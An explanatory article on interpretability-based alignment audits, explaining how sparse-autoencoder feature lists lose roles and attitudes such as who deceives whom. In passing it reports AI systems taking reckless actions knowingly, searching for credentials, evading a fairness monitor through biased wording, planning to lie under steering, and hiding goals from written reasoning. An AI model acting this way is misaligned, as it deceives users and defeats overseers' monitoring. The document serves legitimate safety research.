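# What feature lists miss about who does what to whom in audits of AI models

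## What is a feature list, and how do auditors use one?

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has undesired objectives. Auditors do much of this work by studying behaviour. They question the model, place it in staged situations and read what it writes. But a model with a hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without disclosing it, may behave well while someone is checking. Some auditors therefore also examine the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, as part of the field of interpretability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew on such analyses in June 2026 when it assessed its model Mythos 5. The company concluded that when the model takes reckless actions in a user's service, it is aware that they are transgressive.

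Readers can't interpret the raw numbers, so auditors often translate them into a feature list. The list gives the concepts that appear to be active while the model processes a piece of text, each with a strength and a short label, such as "deception", "user" or "harm". It can show that deception is involved without showing who is deceiving whom.

### From a vector to a short list

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a numbered place in the text, called its token position. Most current models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Layers also copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the word "fee" may contain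 a lot of information about the sentences before it.

Interpretability researchers commonly assume that such a vector is a weighted sum of features. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the model's internal activity that they take to stand for one concept or property. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the idealised form:

x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here x is the vector at one position, each vᵢ is a feature's direction (with length one), and aᵢ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features most of the time. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, the inner product of x and vᵢ is roughly aᵢ. For example, if a vector consists of 0.9 of "concealment", 0.6 of "money" and 0.4 of "lender", its inner product with the "money" direction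 is about 0.6, because the other two directions contribute almost nothing.

Models appear to represent more features than the vector has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions therefore overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

The auditor does not know the directions in advance and usually finds them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder computes one number for every feature in the dictionary by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant, and setting any negative result to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild x. Training penalises the gap between x and the rebuilt version, and also the total strength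 of the active features, which keeps the list short.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The largest had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on each token. A person can work with a list of that length, but it is incomplete. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% may be missing. The model could also name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

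*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a harsher test. When researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features, the model's text prediction dropped to the level of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Both results date from 2024, but in general, a concept's absence from a feature list is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

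### How a feature gets its label

An SAE produces directions without labels. To write a label, a person or (far more often) a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and notes what they seem to share. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the test that usually follows. A language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other texts, and the correlation between the predicted and real activations is the feature's interpretability score.

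A label can pass this test and still be too broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features from two small models that experts had labelled by hand. The labels averaged about three words, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. McCann calculates that knowing a feature's label still leaves, on average, the equivalent of about seven candidate features. The interpretability score does not reflect this because it measures whether a label predicts when a feature fires, not whether the label would work equally well for neighbouring features.

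The problem is probably smaller in a typical audit than the 82.1% figure suggests. The largest groups of identical labels in that collection nearly all concern grammar, and many of the duplicates are in different layers of the model, whereas an auditor may be using an SAE for a single layer. McCann expects machine-written labels to duplicate each other at least as often but did not measure them.

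A single feature can cover very different situations. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "secrecy or discreetness", and its strongest examples include a black-ops unit, a person who might have given money to a synagogue under a pseudonym, and companies compelled by secret law. These examples differ in who is hiding something and from whom, and one of the secrets is an act of charity. The label fits all of them because it omits everything that distinguishes them.

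Labels can also be wrong, or attach to features that have no meaning. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability specialists assess the machine-written explanations of 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each specialist judged between 45 and 51% of the features to be well explained. Most of the rest activated on texts with no coherent pattern.

Those percentages are rough. Each specialist gave a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred features, and a classifier then extended the verdicts to the other sixteen thousand. Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 features that one of them had judged with a language model's help. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the hand verdicts scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29, although the reference set leaned towards hard cases.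 The more useful finding may be that 58% of the patternless features in the reference set counted as well explained on the automatic scores alone.

Sharkey and colleagues sensibly conclude that a label is a hypothesis about a feature and still needs validation. They also cite an older experiment on the language model BERT, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

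### Three loans with one set of labels

In one example, an assistant compares loan offers for a user, and someone in the conversation is concealing something. The example has three versions, which differ in who is concealing it.

| Version | Who conceals | What | From whom | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The assistant | A fee | The user | Steers the user towards the lender's offer |
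| Two | The lender | A fee | The user | Prepares to expose the fee |
| Three | The user | Some income | The lender | Compares offers as asked |

The labels "concealment", "money", "user" and "lender" fit every row, but an auditor would want to respond to the three versions very differently. In version one, the assistant is betraying the person it works for, which is about as serious as a finding gets in this setting. In version two, it is doing its job well. In version three, the user is misleading a third party, and what the assistant should do depends on the developer's policy and on what the assistant knows.

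The example is invented, and real lists would not match so neatly. Feature strengths would vary with the wording, and a large enough dictionary might contain a narrower feature, such as one for a seller who misleads a customer. Templeton and colleagues found that features split as dictionaries grow. A single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to eleven finer ones in the largest. An auditor would have to check whether such a feature exists for the relation at issue.

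The auditor can also read the transcript, which is probably enough in version two, since the assistant's reply will name the fee. Auditors most need the internal evidence in cases like version one, where the transcript may show nothing wrong because the fee is just missing from an otherwise helpful comparison.

### The steps of an audit

Anthropic described one procedure in its April 2026 system card, a public safety report, for the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company began with a list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). It then used pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE features that matched each concept. In the loan example, pairs that contrast concealment with openness will turn up features for concealment in general. To find a feature for the assistant's own concealment, an auditor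 would need pairs in which both texts involve concealment but someone different does the hiding in each.

Anthropic next examined transcripts sampled periodically from post-training, the later phase of training in which a developer shapes a model's conduct. A transcript can run to thousands of tokens, each with its own feature list, so auditors pool the lists by averaging or otherwise combining feature activity over many tokens before they read it. Anthropic took each feature's maximum activity over the transcript and flagged the transcript if that maximum fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

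The pooling method affects what information the feature list keeps. Suppose "concealment" reaches strength 8 on three tokens of a 1,200-token loan conversation and is zero elsewhere. The maximum is 8 and the average is 0.02. The maximum keeps the spike but drops its location, so the auditor can't tell whether it came from the lender's brochure or the assistant's advice. The average can hide the spike altogether. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study of a model that Anthropic had built to be deceptive, reports a similar effect. The features separated concealing from confessing answers only when measured on the assistant's responses alone, and pooling over full conversations removed the difference. Measuring only the assistant's turns is an obvious improvement, but it does not separate version one from version two, because an assistant that exposes a lender's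 trick also has to talk about concealment in its own turn.

A flagged transcript only gives auditors something to investigate. Anthropic had a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into clusters and discard those in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model merely reading about the concept or writing a story whose character invoked it. People then reviewed the most concerning clusters by hand. This filter partly establishes who is doing what, but it does so through another model's reading of the text, because the feature's activity was high in both the discarded and the remaining transcripts.

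During the review, auditors compare the flagged passage with the feature's label and with its strongest examples from other texts, which helps expose a bad label. They may also check whether the model used the feature at all. For a factual prompt about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, Templeton and colleagues removed features one at a time to see which affected the model's answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, a step in the model's reasoning, ranked 70th by activity. The researchers chose this prompt because it was a clear example, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

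Instead of using the dictionary, some auditors train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the model's internal activity. They collect examples with and without the property, record the vectors and fit a direction that separates the two groups. A probe can target a concept for which the SAE has no feature, but Wattenberg and Viégas warn that probes easily pick up spurious correlations. If every dishonest example in the training set mentions a fee and no honest one does, the probe may detect mentions of fees rather than dishonesty.

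The last step is steering. The auditor adds or removes a feature's direction while the model runs, to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is the best check that a feature causes a behaviour rather than just accompanying it. When Templeton and colleagues raised the "secrecy or discreetness" feature to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user.

An auditor cannot assume that strengthening a "concealment" feature will produce more concealment. Anthropic took an episode in which Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials and strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The model searched less, because it more often stopped and refused. Weakening the same feature also reduced the searching, but because the idea did not come up and the model did the task by ordinary means.

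Even a clean result doesn't show who is hiding something in the loan example. Suppose the auditor strengthens "concealment" in version two and the assistant, which was about to expose the fee, now hides it. That would be good evidence that the feature can make the assistant hide things. But in the original conversation, the same feature was active because of what the lender had done.

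## Which safety questions turn on who does what to whom?

Some audit questions are only about what a model knows, such as whether it has learned about nerve agents. For these, it matters little who is discussing what with whom. Many other safety questions depend on how the active concepts are related. In the loan example, "concealment" was active whether the assistant, the lender or the user was hiding something.

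A feature list can leave out two kinds of information. The first is the role each party plays in an event, such as deceiver or deceived. Linguists call the doer the agent and the one affected the patient. The second is a stance toward a complete statement, such as believing it, wanting it to come true or supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call this a propositional attitude.

### Similar concepts, different responses

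Each row of this table pairs two invented situations that share most or all of their concepts. The last column gives the auditor's response to each, in order.

| Safety question | One version | Reversed version | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deceives whom? (roles) | The assistant misleads the user about a deadline. | The user misleads the assistant about a deadline. | Investigates the assistant for deception, or tests how easily users can fool it |
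| Who benefits and who is harmed? (roles) | The assistant drafts a lease that favours the landlord over its user, the tenant. | The assistant drafts a lease that favours its user, the tenant, over the landlord. | Looks for a reason why the assistant worked against its user, or checks only that the terms are lawful |
| Is the target the user or a third party? (roles) | The assistant tells the user where her neighbour is. | The assistant tells the neighbour where the user is. | Tests whether the model helps people stalk others, or whether it leaks its users' data |
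| Is the act intended or reported? (attitude) | The assistant plans for the intern to delete the logs. | The assistant reports that the intern deleted the logs. | Stops the assistant, or checks whether the report is true |
| Is the act intended or refused? (attitude) | The assistant agrees to delete the logs. | The assistant refuses to delete the logs. | Stops the assistant, or checks that it kept to its refusal |
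| What does one party believe about another's beliefs? (both) | The assistant knows the user thinks the backup worked. | The assistant thinks the user knows the backup worked. | Checks whether the assistant is hiding a failure, or whether it missed one |

A feature list would probably separate some of these pairs. A large dictionary may well contain features for planning, reporting and refusing, which would help with the rows about the logs. But a model can plan to delete logs without writing about a plan, and it can discuss someone else's plan at length.

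"The assistant thinks the user knows the backup worked" and "the assistant knows the user thinks the backup worked" use the same words in a different order. Nobody can know something false, so in the first case the assistant must itself believe the backup worked. If the backup failed, the assistant's silence comes from a mistaken belief. In the second case, the assistant may have seen the error message and said nothing.

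Deception raises several of these questions at once. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. To confirm a case, an auditor has to identify the deceiver and the target, find out what the target was meant to believe, and show that the deceiver tried to cause that belief in order to achieve something.

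Intent is the hardest part. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't detect. The model may have planned to evade the monitor, or just picked up a habit of describing some people harshly. The roles and the harm to applicants are the same in both cases. But a model that plans might evade the next monitor too, whereas retraining on fairer data might be enough to remove a habit.

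### Chalmers's argument for propositions and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that safety work needs more than a list of concepts. A proposition is roughly what a sentence states, and it can be true or false. "Golden Gate Bridge" and "large" are concepts, while "the Golden Gate Bridge is large" expresses a proposition. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the search for a system's concepts, from propositional interpretability, the search for its attitudes to propositions.

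The concepts active in a system don't determine which proposition it represents, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active for "Kill humans" and for "Don't kill humans". The proposition doesn't determine the system's attitude toward it either. A system may believe that a war has broken out, or it may have a war as its goal. Chalmers gives a parallel case from AI ethics, in which a system believes that members of a demographic group are often denied loans or has their denial as a goal. A model that studies discrimination ought to have that belief, but no lender should use a model with that goal.

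A feature list can distinguish the two instructions in the "kill humans" pair if it includes a feature for negation, but the problem returns when there are two actions. "Warn the guards, don't kill them" and "Kill the guards, don't warn them" both involve warning, killing, guards and negation, and they differ in which action the negation applies to.

Chalmers also distinguishes currently active attitudes from standing ones. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. In a neural network, active attitudes would be found in the activity and standing ones in the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. A feature list covers only activity, so it could miss a hidden objective that plays no part in the audited conversations, even if every label were perfect.

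### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal. A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about an AI system and record its propositional attitudes over time. In his example of a chess program, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement (with a subjective probability of 80%) that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

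For an assistant that sells subscriptions, a worrying log might look like this:

- Goal: the user signs today.
- Judgement (credence 0.9): the user has not noticed the renewal clause.
- Goal: the user does not notice the renewal clause.

A feature list for the same conversation might contain "user", "signing", "renewal clause" and "noticing", but the strengths of these features can't replace the credence. A strength of 0.9 on "noticing" means the feature is quite active, but 0.9 isn't the probability that anyone has noticed anything.

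A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible, since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, the most significant ones, or those that match a query. Queries would suit auditors best, because they could ask for every goal that involves keeping something from the user. He would also like logs to show the reasons for each attitude by linking it to the earlier ones that led to it. He expects all this to take decades.

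Chalmers's assessment of SAEs is mixed. Their great advantage is that nobody has to specify in advance what to look for, so they can find concepts an auditor would not have thought of. A running record of feature lists might be a step towards a thought log, but it would mix different kinds of entries. He notes that a "sycophancy" feature is active when a model flatters someone, but a system can flatter without a concept of flattery. Other features might stand for whole propositions, such as that some code is unsafe, or for attitudes such as uncertainty.

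Chalmers rules out a separate feature for every proposition, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model can represent 1,000 parties and 100 things that one party can do to another. These combine into almost 100 million statements of who did what to whom, about three times the number of features in the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each statement could also be a belief, a goal or a supposition. A model must therefore build most propositions by combining concepts, and an auditor would need to read the combination. Chalmers points to propositional probes, which detect when two concepts belong together, as one way to start.

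The closest thing to a thought log today is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It consists of full sentences and often includes goals and probabilities. But Chalmers warns that it can misrepresent what the model is computing and omit important attitudes. This is a serious weakness in an audit for hidden objectives, because a model may have a reason to keep its goal out of its written reasoning.

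### Could several logs fit the same model?

One objection is that there may be no single correct thought log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, takes this argument from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. On their view, an interpreter attributes whichever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what an agent does. But several incompatible sets may make equally good sense of it, in which case the log's contents would depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

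Suppose an assistant doesn't tell a patient about a drug's side effects. Perhaps it wants the patient to stay calm and believes that hearing about the side effects would be frightening. Or perhaps it wants to sell the drug and believes that they would put the patient off. An auditor could test this with a patient who has already paid. If the assistant still doesn't mention the side effects, the sales explanation looks less plausible, but someone could defend it by supposing that the assistant also believes the patient might ask for a refund.

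Chalmers has a partial answer. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, but an AI auditor can also use the network's weights, activity and training history. This should rule out many interpretations that behaviour alone would allow. More than one may remain, and Chalmers accepts that nobody has a complete theory of how to derive a system's attitudes from such facts.

Auditors often don't need to settle on a single interpretation. Under both explanations of its silence, the assistant deliberately withheld the side effects, which is enough to justify an investigation. The explanations differ on its motive, which matters more when developers decide how to fix the problem.

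The objection does count against inferring a model's attitudes from its internals alone. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A model whose instructions describe a product as safe might do either. They argue that current probes are too coarse to tell the difference, because both states can influence what the model writes across many topics. They would vary the situation instead, because beliefs should respond to evidence and stay fairly stable between contexts, while acceptance should shift with the practical stakes.

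Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for deception. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The owner has been fooled, but the dog may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at a clearly sceptical owner, that suggests a learned response. The test is harder to run on a language model, because changing the prompt can change what the model believes as well as what it chooses to reveal.

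In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that predictability generally rises with capability. This is encouraging for thought logging, but auditors looking for hidden objectives mainly need to know about a model's goals rather than its beliefs.

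### Are propositions the right unit?

A second objection is that networks may not work with propositions at all. Suppose one network stores the fact that a door is locked and, separately, the fact that the door is locked or the window is open. Another network stores only the first fact and works out the second when asked. The two networks could have identical logs of standing beliefs, even though they compute the answer differently and might fail in different situations. On this view, auditors should describe the computation itself rather than beliefs and goals.

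Chalmers replies by proposing generalized propositional attitudes, which include any state that represents the world as being some way or aims to make it some way. His argument therefore doesn't need human-style beliefs or a network built out of sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings counts, as does a thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees and its goal of reaching 70. Researchers can refine these categories as they learn more about AI systems. Chalmers accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but he claims that describing a system's attitudes gives people reasons they can understand and generalisations that the algorithmic account may miss.

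This reply is good enough for auditors, who have to report whether a model is trying to harm someone and can't do that in terms of vectors. But if a thermostat has goals, finding that a model has goals isn't very informative, so the auditor also has to show what the goal is, how stable it is and what the model would do to achieve it.

Chalmers has since adopted the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for language models. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a quasi-belief is defined exactly as interpretivists define belief, but without the claim that it is a real belief. This avoids arguments about whether models have minds, but the problem of multiple interpretations remains because it comes from the interpretivist definition itself.

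### Missing roles and missing attitudes

A tool that recovered every role perfectly could still miss the attitude. If it reports "assistant deceives user", that might be the assistant's plan, a possibility it is considering in order to avoid it, or a line from a news story the user pasted in. A tool that recovered only attitudes might report a goal along with "deceive", "assistant" and "user", but the auditor couldn't tell whether the goal was to deceive the user or to stop the user from deceiving the assistant.

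Experiments on small open models suggest that they represent content and attitude at least partly separately. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small part of the model's internal state that controlled its answer about what Anna thinks. When they copied that part from another text, the answer changed to the other text's colour. The same part controlled the answer about the cup's real colour, with 87 to 95% of its usual effect across three models, so it seems to hold a colour without marking whether the colour is believed or real.

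A different component at the end of the question determined which colour the model gave. Copying it from a text about another object switched the answer between Anna's colour and the real one in every test case, without bringing in the other object's colour. An auditor who read only the stored colour would miss whether it came from the belief or from reality. In one model, however, a probe trained on the vectors at the colour word could tell the two apart perfectly.

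Finer distinctions may be harder to detect. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han tested several other ways of describing things that aren't presently the case, including dreams, films, hypotheticals and the past. The part of the internal state that controlled one type of context also controlled the others well above chance, although it still contained some differences between the types. A tool that detected this shared signal might show that a deletion is not a present fact without showing whether someone imagines, believes or remembers it.

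These experiments use short sentences about simple properties, mostly colours, and they concern what characters in a text believe. An audit for hidden objectives needs the model's own goals, so it also has to identify who holds each goal. This is another question about roles, since a "goal" feature may be active because the user has a goal. Attributing a goal to "the model" may also be too broad. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a person chatting with a model is best understood as talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation. If so, an auditor who finds a worrying goal in one conversation should check whether it recurs in others before attributing it to the model in general.

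Roles are easier to study than attitudes, such as a model's goals, because the correct answers are clearer. When a sentence describes one person deceiving another, it is usually clear who deceived whom, and a researcher can swap the two people and know what should change.

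## When does a list of active features lose the relation?

Swapping two people in a sentence doesn't change which concepts it contains. If a model's activity were a plain sum of features, the swap wouldn't change the vector either, because addition ignores order. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a duck and a capybara. If a model represented a scene containing both animals by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, the total would be the same whether the duck was perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Adding a "perched" vector wouldn't help, since both totals would include it.

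Language models can often tell apart scenes that differ only in who does what to whom, so they must represent more than a list of active features. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show the same thing with a much simpler task. They trained small networks to read six numbers into one vector and then write them out, either in the same order or reversed. A plain sum of number features is identical for 2, 1, 7 and for 2, 7, 1, so a network that stored only the sum couldn't reliably write the numbers in the right order. All the networks reached perfect accuracy, so they must have stored the order too.

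In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that this ability requires structured mental representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, warn that correct behaviour doesn't prove that a system has such representations. In one test, animals saw two identical shapes and had to choose another pair of identical shapes, but some passed just by responding to how varied the shapes were. A model might likewise answer that a lender deceived a regulator because that is more common than the reverse. Testing it on a role-reversed pair, meaning two texts with the same parties and action but swapped roles, guards against this because a guess based on plausibility will be right for only one of them.

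Researchers use the term binding for whatever ties a party to its role inside the model. A model could bind parties to roles in several ways, and an SAE would produce a different kind of list for each.

### Role-specific copies

Suppose x is the vector for the deceiver and y is the vector for the deceived. Before adding them, the model could transform each one with its own matrix, which is a fixed rule for turning one vector into another:

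r = Ax + By

"The assistant deceives the user" becomes A(assistant) + B(user), and the reverse becomes A(user) + B(assistant). If A and B map features to unrelated directions, these four terms are nearly at right angles. The inner product of r with A(assistant) is then about 1 for the original sentence and about 0 for the reversed one. However, the model has to fit two directions per concept into the same space, which increases interference between features.

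Transformers could plausibly do something like this, because their attention heads, which copy information between token positions, multiply whatever they copy by a matrix. The match is only approximate. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a single head's matrix passes on only part of a vector, and that different heads aren't guaranteed to use unrelated directions.

In an idealised case with m concepts and two roles, they calculate that an SAE would find 2m features, two for every concept. They call these duplicates echo features. More complicated structures produce more echoes. A model could represent "the regulator suspects that the lender deceived the user" by applying the matrices once for each level of nesting. With two branches at each level, a structure three levels deep has eight places at the bottom, so one concept could have eight echoes.

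Echo features preserve the roles because a different copy of "assistant" is active when the assistant is the deceiver. But both copies activate on texts about assistants, so both could easily get the label "assistant", much like the duplicate labels McCann counted. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many features in a dictionary onto their near-duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence of echoes and would let an auditor sort the features by role.

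Echoes also complicate steering. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one. Toxicity then has two directions, one for a toxic current token and one for a toxic previous token. The last word of a prompt is usually harmless in itself, so a probe trained on last words would learn the direction for the previous token. If the model's next word depends more on the direction for the current token, removing the one the probe found would have little effect. An auditor who removes a "deception" feature and sees no change in behaviour should check for echoes before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

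There is some evidence that real language models have role-specific features. Zhang and McCoy recorded the vector at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained SAEs on these vectors and looked for features that matched a word in a particular role, such as "actor" as the subject. They tested three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In 94 to 98% of comparisons, the features were more active when the word had that role than when it didn't. Zhang and McCoy describe the code for a word in a role as a product of a word vector and a role vector, mapped into the model's own space. This description accounted for at least 60% of the variation in the vectors, and it is algebraically the same as giving each role its own matrix.

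These SAEs were trained on only one sentence pattern, so there was little to learn apart from which word had which role. A general-purpose dictionary has to cover far more, and it may not have two features for every occupation.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports what look like role features in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". For each of 16 names, an SAE had at least one feature with an average strength of 30 to 52 when that person was the recipient and 0 to 7 when they were the giver. But "Mary" is also the word the model is about to write, so the feature may mean "the next word is Mary" rather than "Mary is the recipient". With names that were new to the SAE, a single feature was the most active one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, so that feature alone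 couldn't show which of them was the recipient.

### One deception, then two

Suppose a conversation involves an assistant, a user and a lender, and exactly one of them deceives exactly one other. Each of the three possible deceivers has two possible targets, so there are six possibilities. A feature list with "deception", "assistant", "user" and "lender" fits all six. If they are equally likely, the auditor still needs log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information to identify who deceived whom, which means answers to two or three yes-or-no questions.

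Role features solve this problem by marking each party as deceiver or deceived. The dictionary needs six of them, two for each of the three parties. Each of the six possible combinations of deceiver and deceived then activates a different pair of features.

Now add a regulator and a second deception:

- The assistant deceives the user, and the lender deceives the regulator.
- The assistant deceives the regulator, and the lender deceives the user.

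Both texts activate the same four role features: "assistant as deceiver", "lender as deceiver", "user as deceived" and "regulator as deceived". The auditor knows that the assistant is deceiving someone but not whether that someone is the user. Only one bit is missing, but it determines whether the assistant has betrayed the person it works for. If the auditor doesn't know how many deceptions there are, seven arrangements fit the list, including one in which the assistant and the lender each deceive both the user and the regulator.

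Better labels can't fix this if the model itself adds the four terms together. The sum A(assistant) + B(user) + A(lender) + B(regulator) is the same for both texts, for the same reason as in the duck and capybara example. No SAE or probe could use that vector to distinguish the texts, and neither could later layers of the model if they had no other information.

One solution is a feature for every ordered pair, such as "assistant deceives user". The number of pair features grows much faster than the number of role features:

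| Parties (n) | Role features, 2n | Pair features, n(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 999,000 |

These numbers are for one type of act. With 100 types, 1,000 parties would need 200,000 role features, compared with almost 100 million pair features.

Another solution is to give each act its own set of role features, such as "assistant as deceiver in act one". Four parties and two acts would need 16 such features. The number grows slowly as long as a text describes few acts at once. But "act one" has no fixed meaning, since it could be a deception in one text and a rescue in another.

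### One feature per combination

The classic way to build pair features is the outer product, r = xyᵀ, a table of every entry of x multiplied by every entry of y. It preserves order, because swapping x and y swaps the table's rows and columns. It is also easy to read, since anyone who knows y can multiply the table by y to recover x, up to a scaling factor.

The problem is the table's size. If x and y each have 4,000 entries, the table has 16 million, so the model would have to compress it into a vector of the original length. Each pair of concepts would then have its own direction, and m concepts could produce up to m² features.

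Most features for specific combinations of roles would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Suppose that, among texts about deception, one in 1,000 has a landlord as the deceiver and one in 1,000 has a tenant as the deceived. If the two are independent, only one in a million of these texts has a landlord deceiving a tenant, and collecting 1,000 examples would take about a billion of them. Landlords and tenants appear together more often than that, but many pairs don't. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for features that are present in the model but out of reach of standard methods. An auditor looking for a rare combination might find only its more common parts.

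Some dictionaries do contain features for combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a small language model whose dictionary had no general feature for English prepositions, but had one for prepositions in scientific or statistical texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. The model could have learned these two features separately, so this doesn't show that it computes outer products. When Wattenberg and Viégas wrote their survey in 2024, the direct evidence was mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, was largely negative, but there were some positive signs in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time.

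### Shared identifiers

Databases connect records by giving them the same ID number, and a model could do something similar. It could add one arbitrary tag to the vectors for "assistant" and "user" and a different tag to those for "lender" and "regulator". Two parties belong to the same act if their tags match. In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas, a fixed matrix extracts the tag from each token's vector t, and the test is whether

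A_id tᵢ ≈ A_id tⱼ

They cite evidence that some transformers use such tags. Tags and role features together would distinguish the two double deceptions without pair features.

Tags are almost the worst case for a feature list. The tag attached to "lender" in one text might be attached to "nurse" in the next. Tags only need to differ from one another within a text, so they may never settle into a fixed set of directions that an SAE could learn. If an SAE did learn a direction for one tag, the examples that activate it most strongly would have nothing in common, and a labeller would have good reason to call it meaningless.

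An auditor could learn nothing about deception from a label such as "tag 7" alone, even if the label were correct. The auditor would have to check which tokens share the tag, and that requires a separate list of active features for each token.

A related option is a pointer, in which the vector for "user" contains the deceiver's position number. A feature for "position 14" means the same thing in every text, so it would be easier to label than a tag. But the auditor would still have to look up which word is at position 14.

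### Four reasons for a missing relation

Suppose an auditor gives a model the text "The assistant deceives the user. The lender deceives the regulator." The resulting feature list doesn't show who deceives whom. This could happen for four reasons, only one of which is a limit of features themselves.

The vector may not contain the relation. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the vector at "lender" can't contain any information about the regulator, who hasn't appeared yet, and no method could recover the lender's victim from it. The auditor should read a later position, such as the final full stop. The model may also never have worked out the relation, because nothing it had to write depended on it.

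Pooling may have discarded the relation. In a text that describes two deceptions, one per sentence, "assistant as deceiver" and "user as deceived" might be active at the end of the first sentence, and the features for the other deceiver and victim at the end of the second. An auditor who reads the two lists separately can match each deceiver with the right victim. Taking the maximum or average over the whole text combines all four features into one list, which would be the same if the victims were swapped. The features are adequate in this case, and the auditor can solve the problem by keeping the lists separate.

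Separate lists can also differ for reasons unrelated to roles. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the features for a noun stay active when adjectives come before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add features without removing any. This held in toy models with sufficiently large SAEs, but in real language models, changes in the set of active features didn't match people's judgements of how much the meaning had changed. An auditor who finds different lists for a role-reversed pair therefore can't assume that the difference represents the roles. The difference should be larger or more consistent than one produced by an irrelevant edit, such as calling the lender "large".

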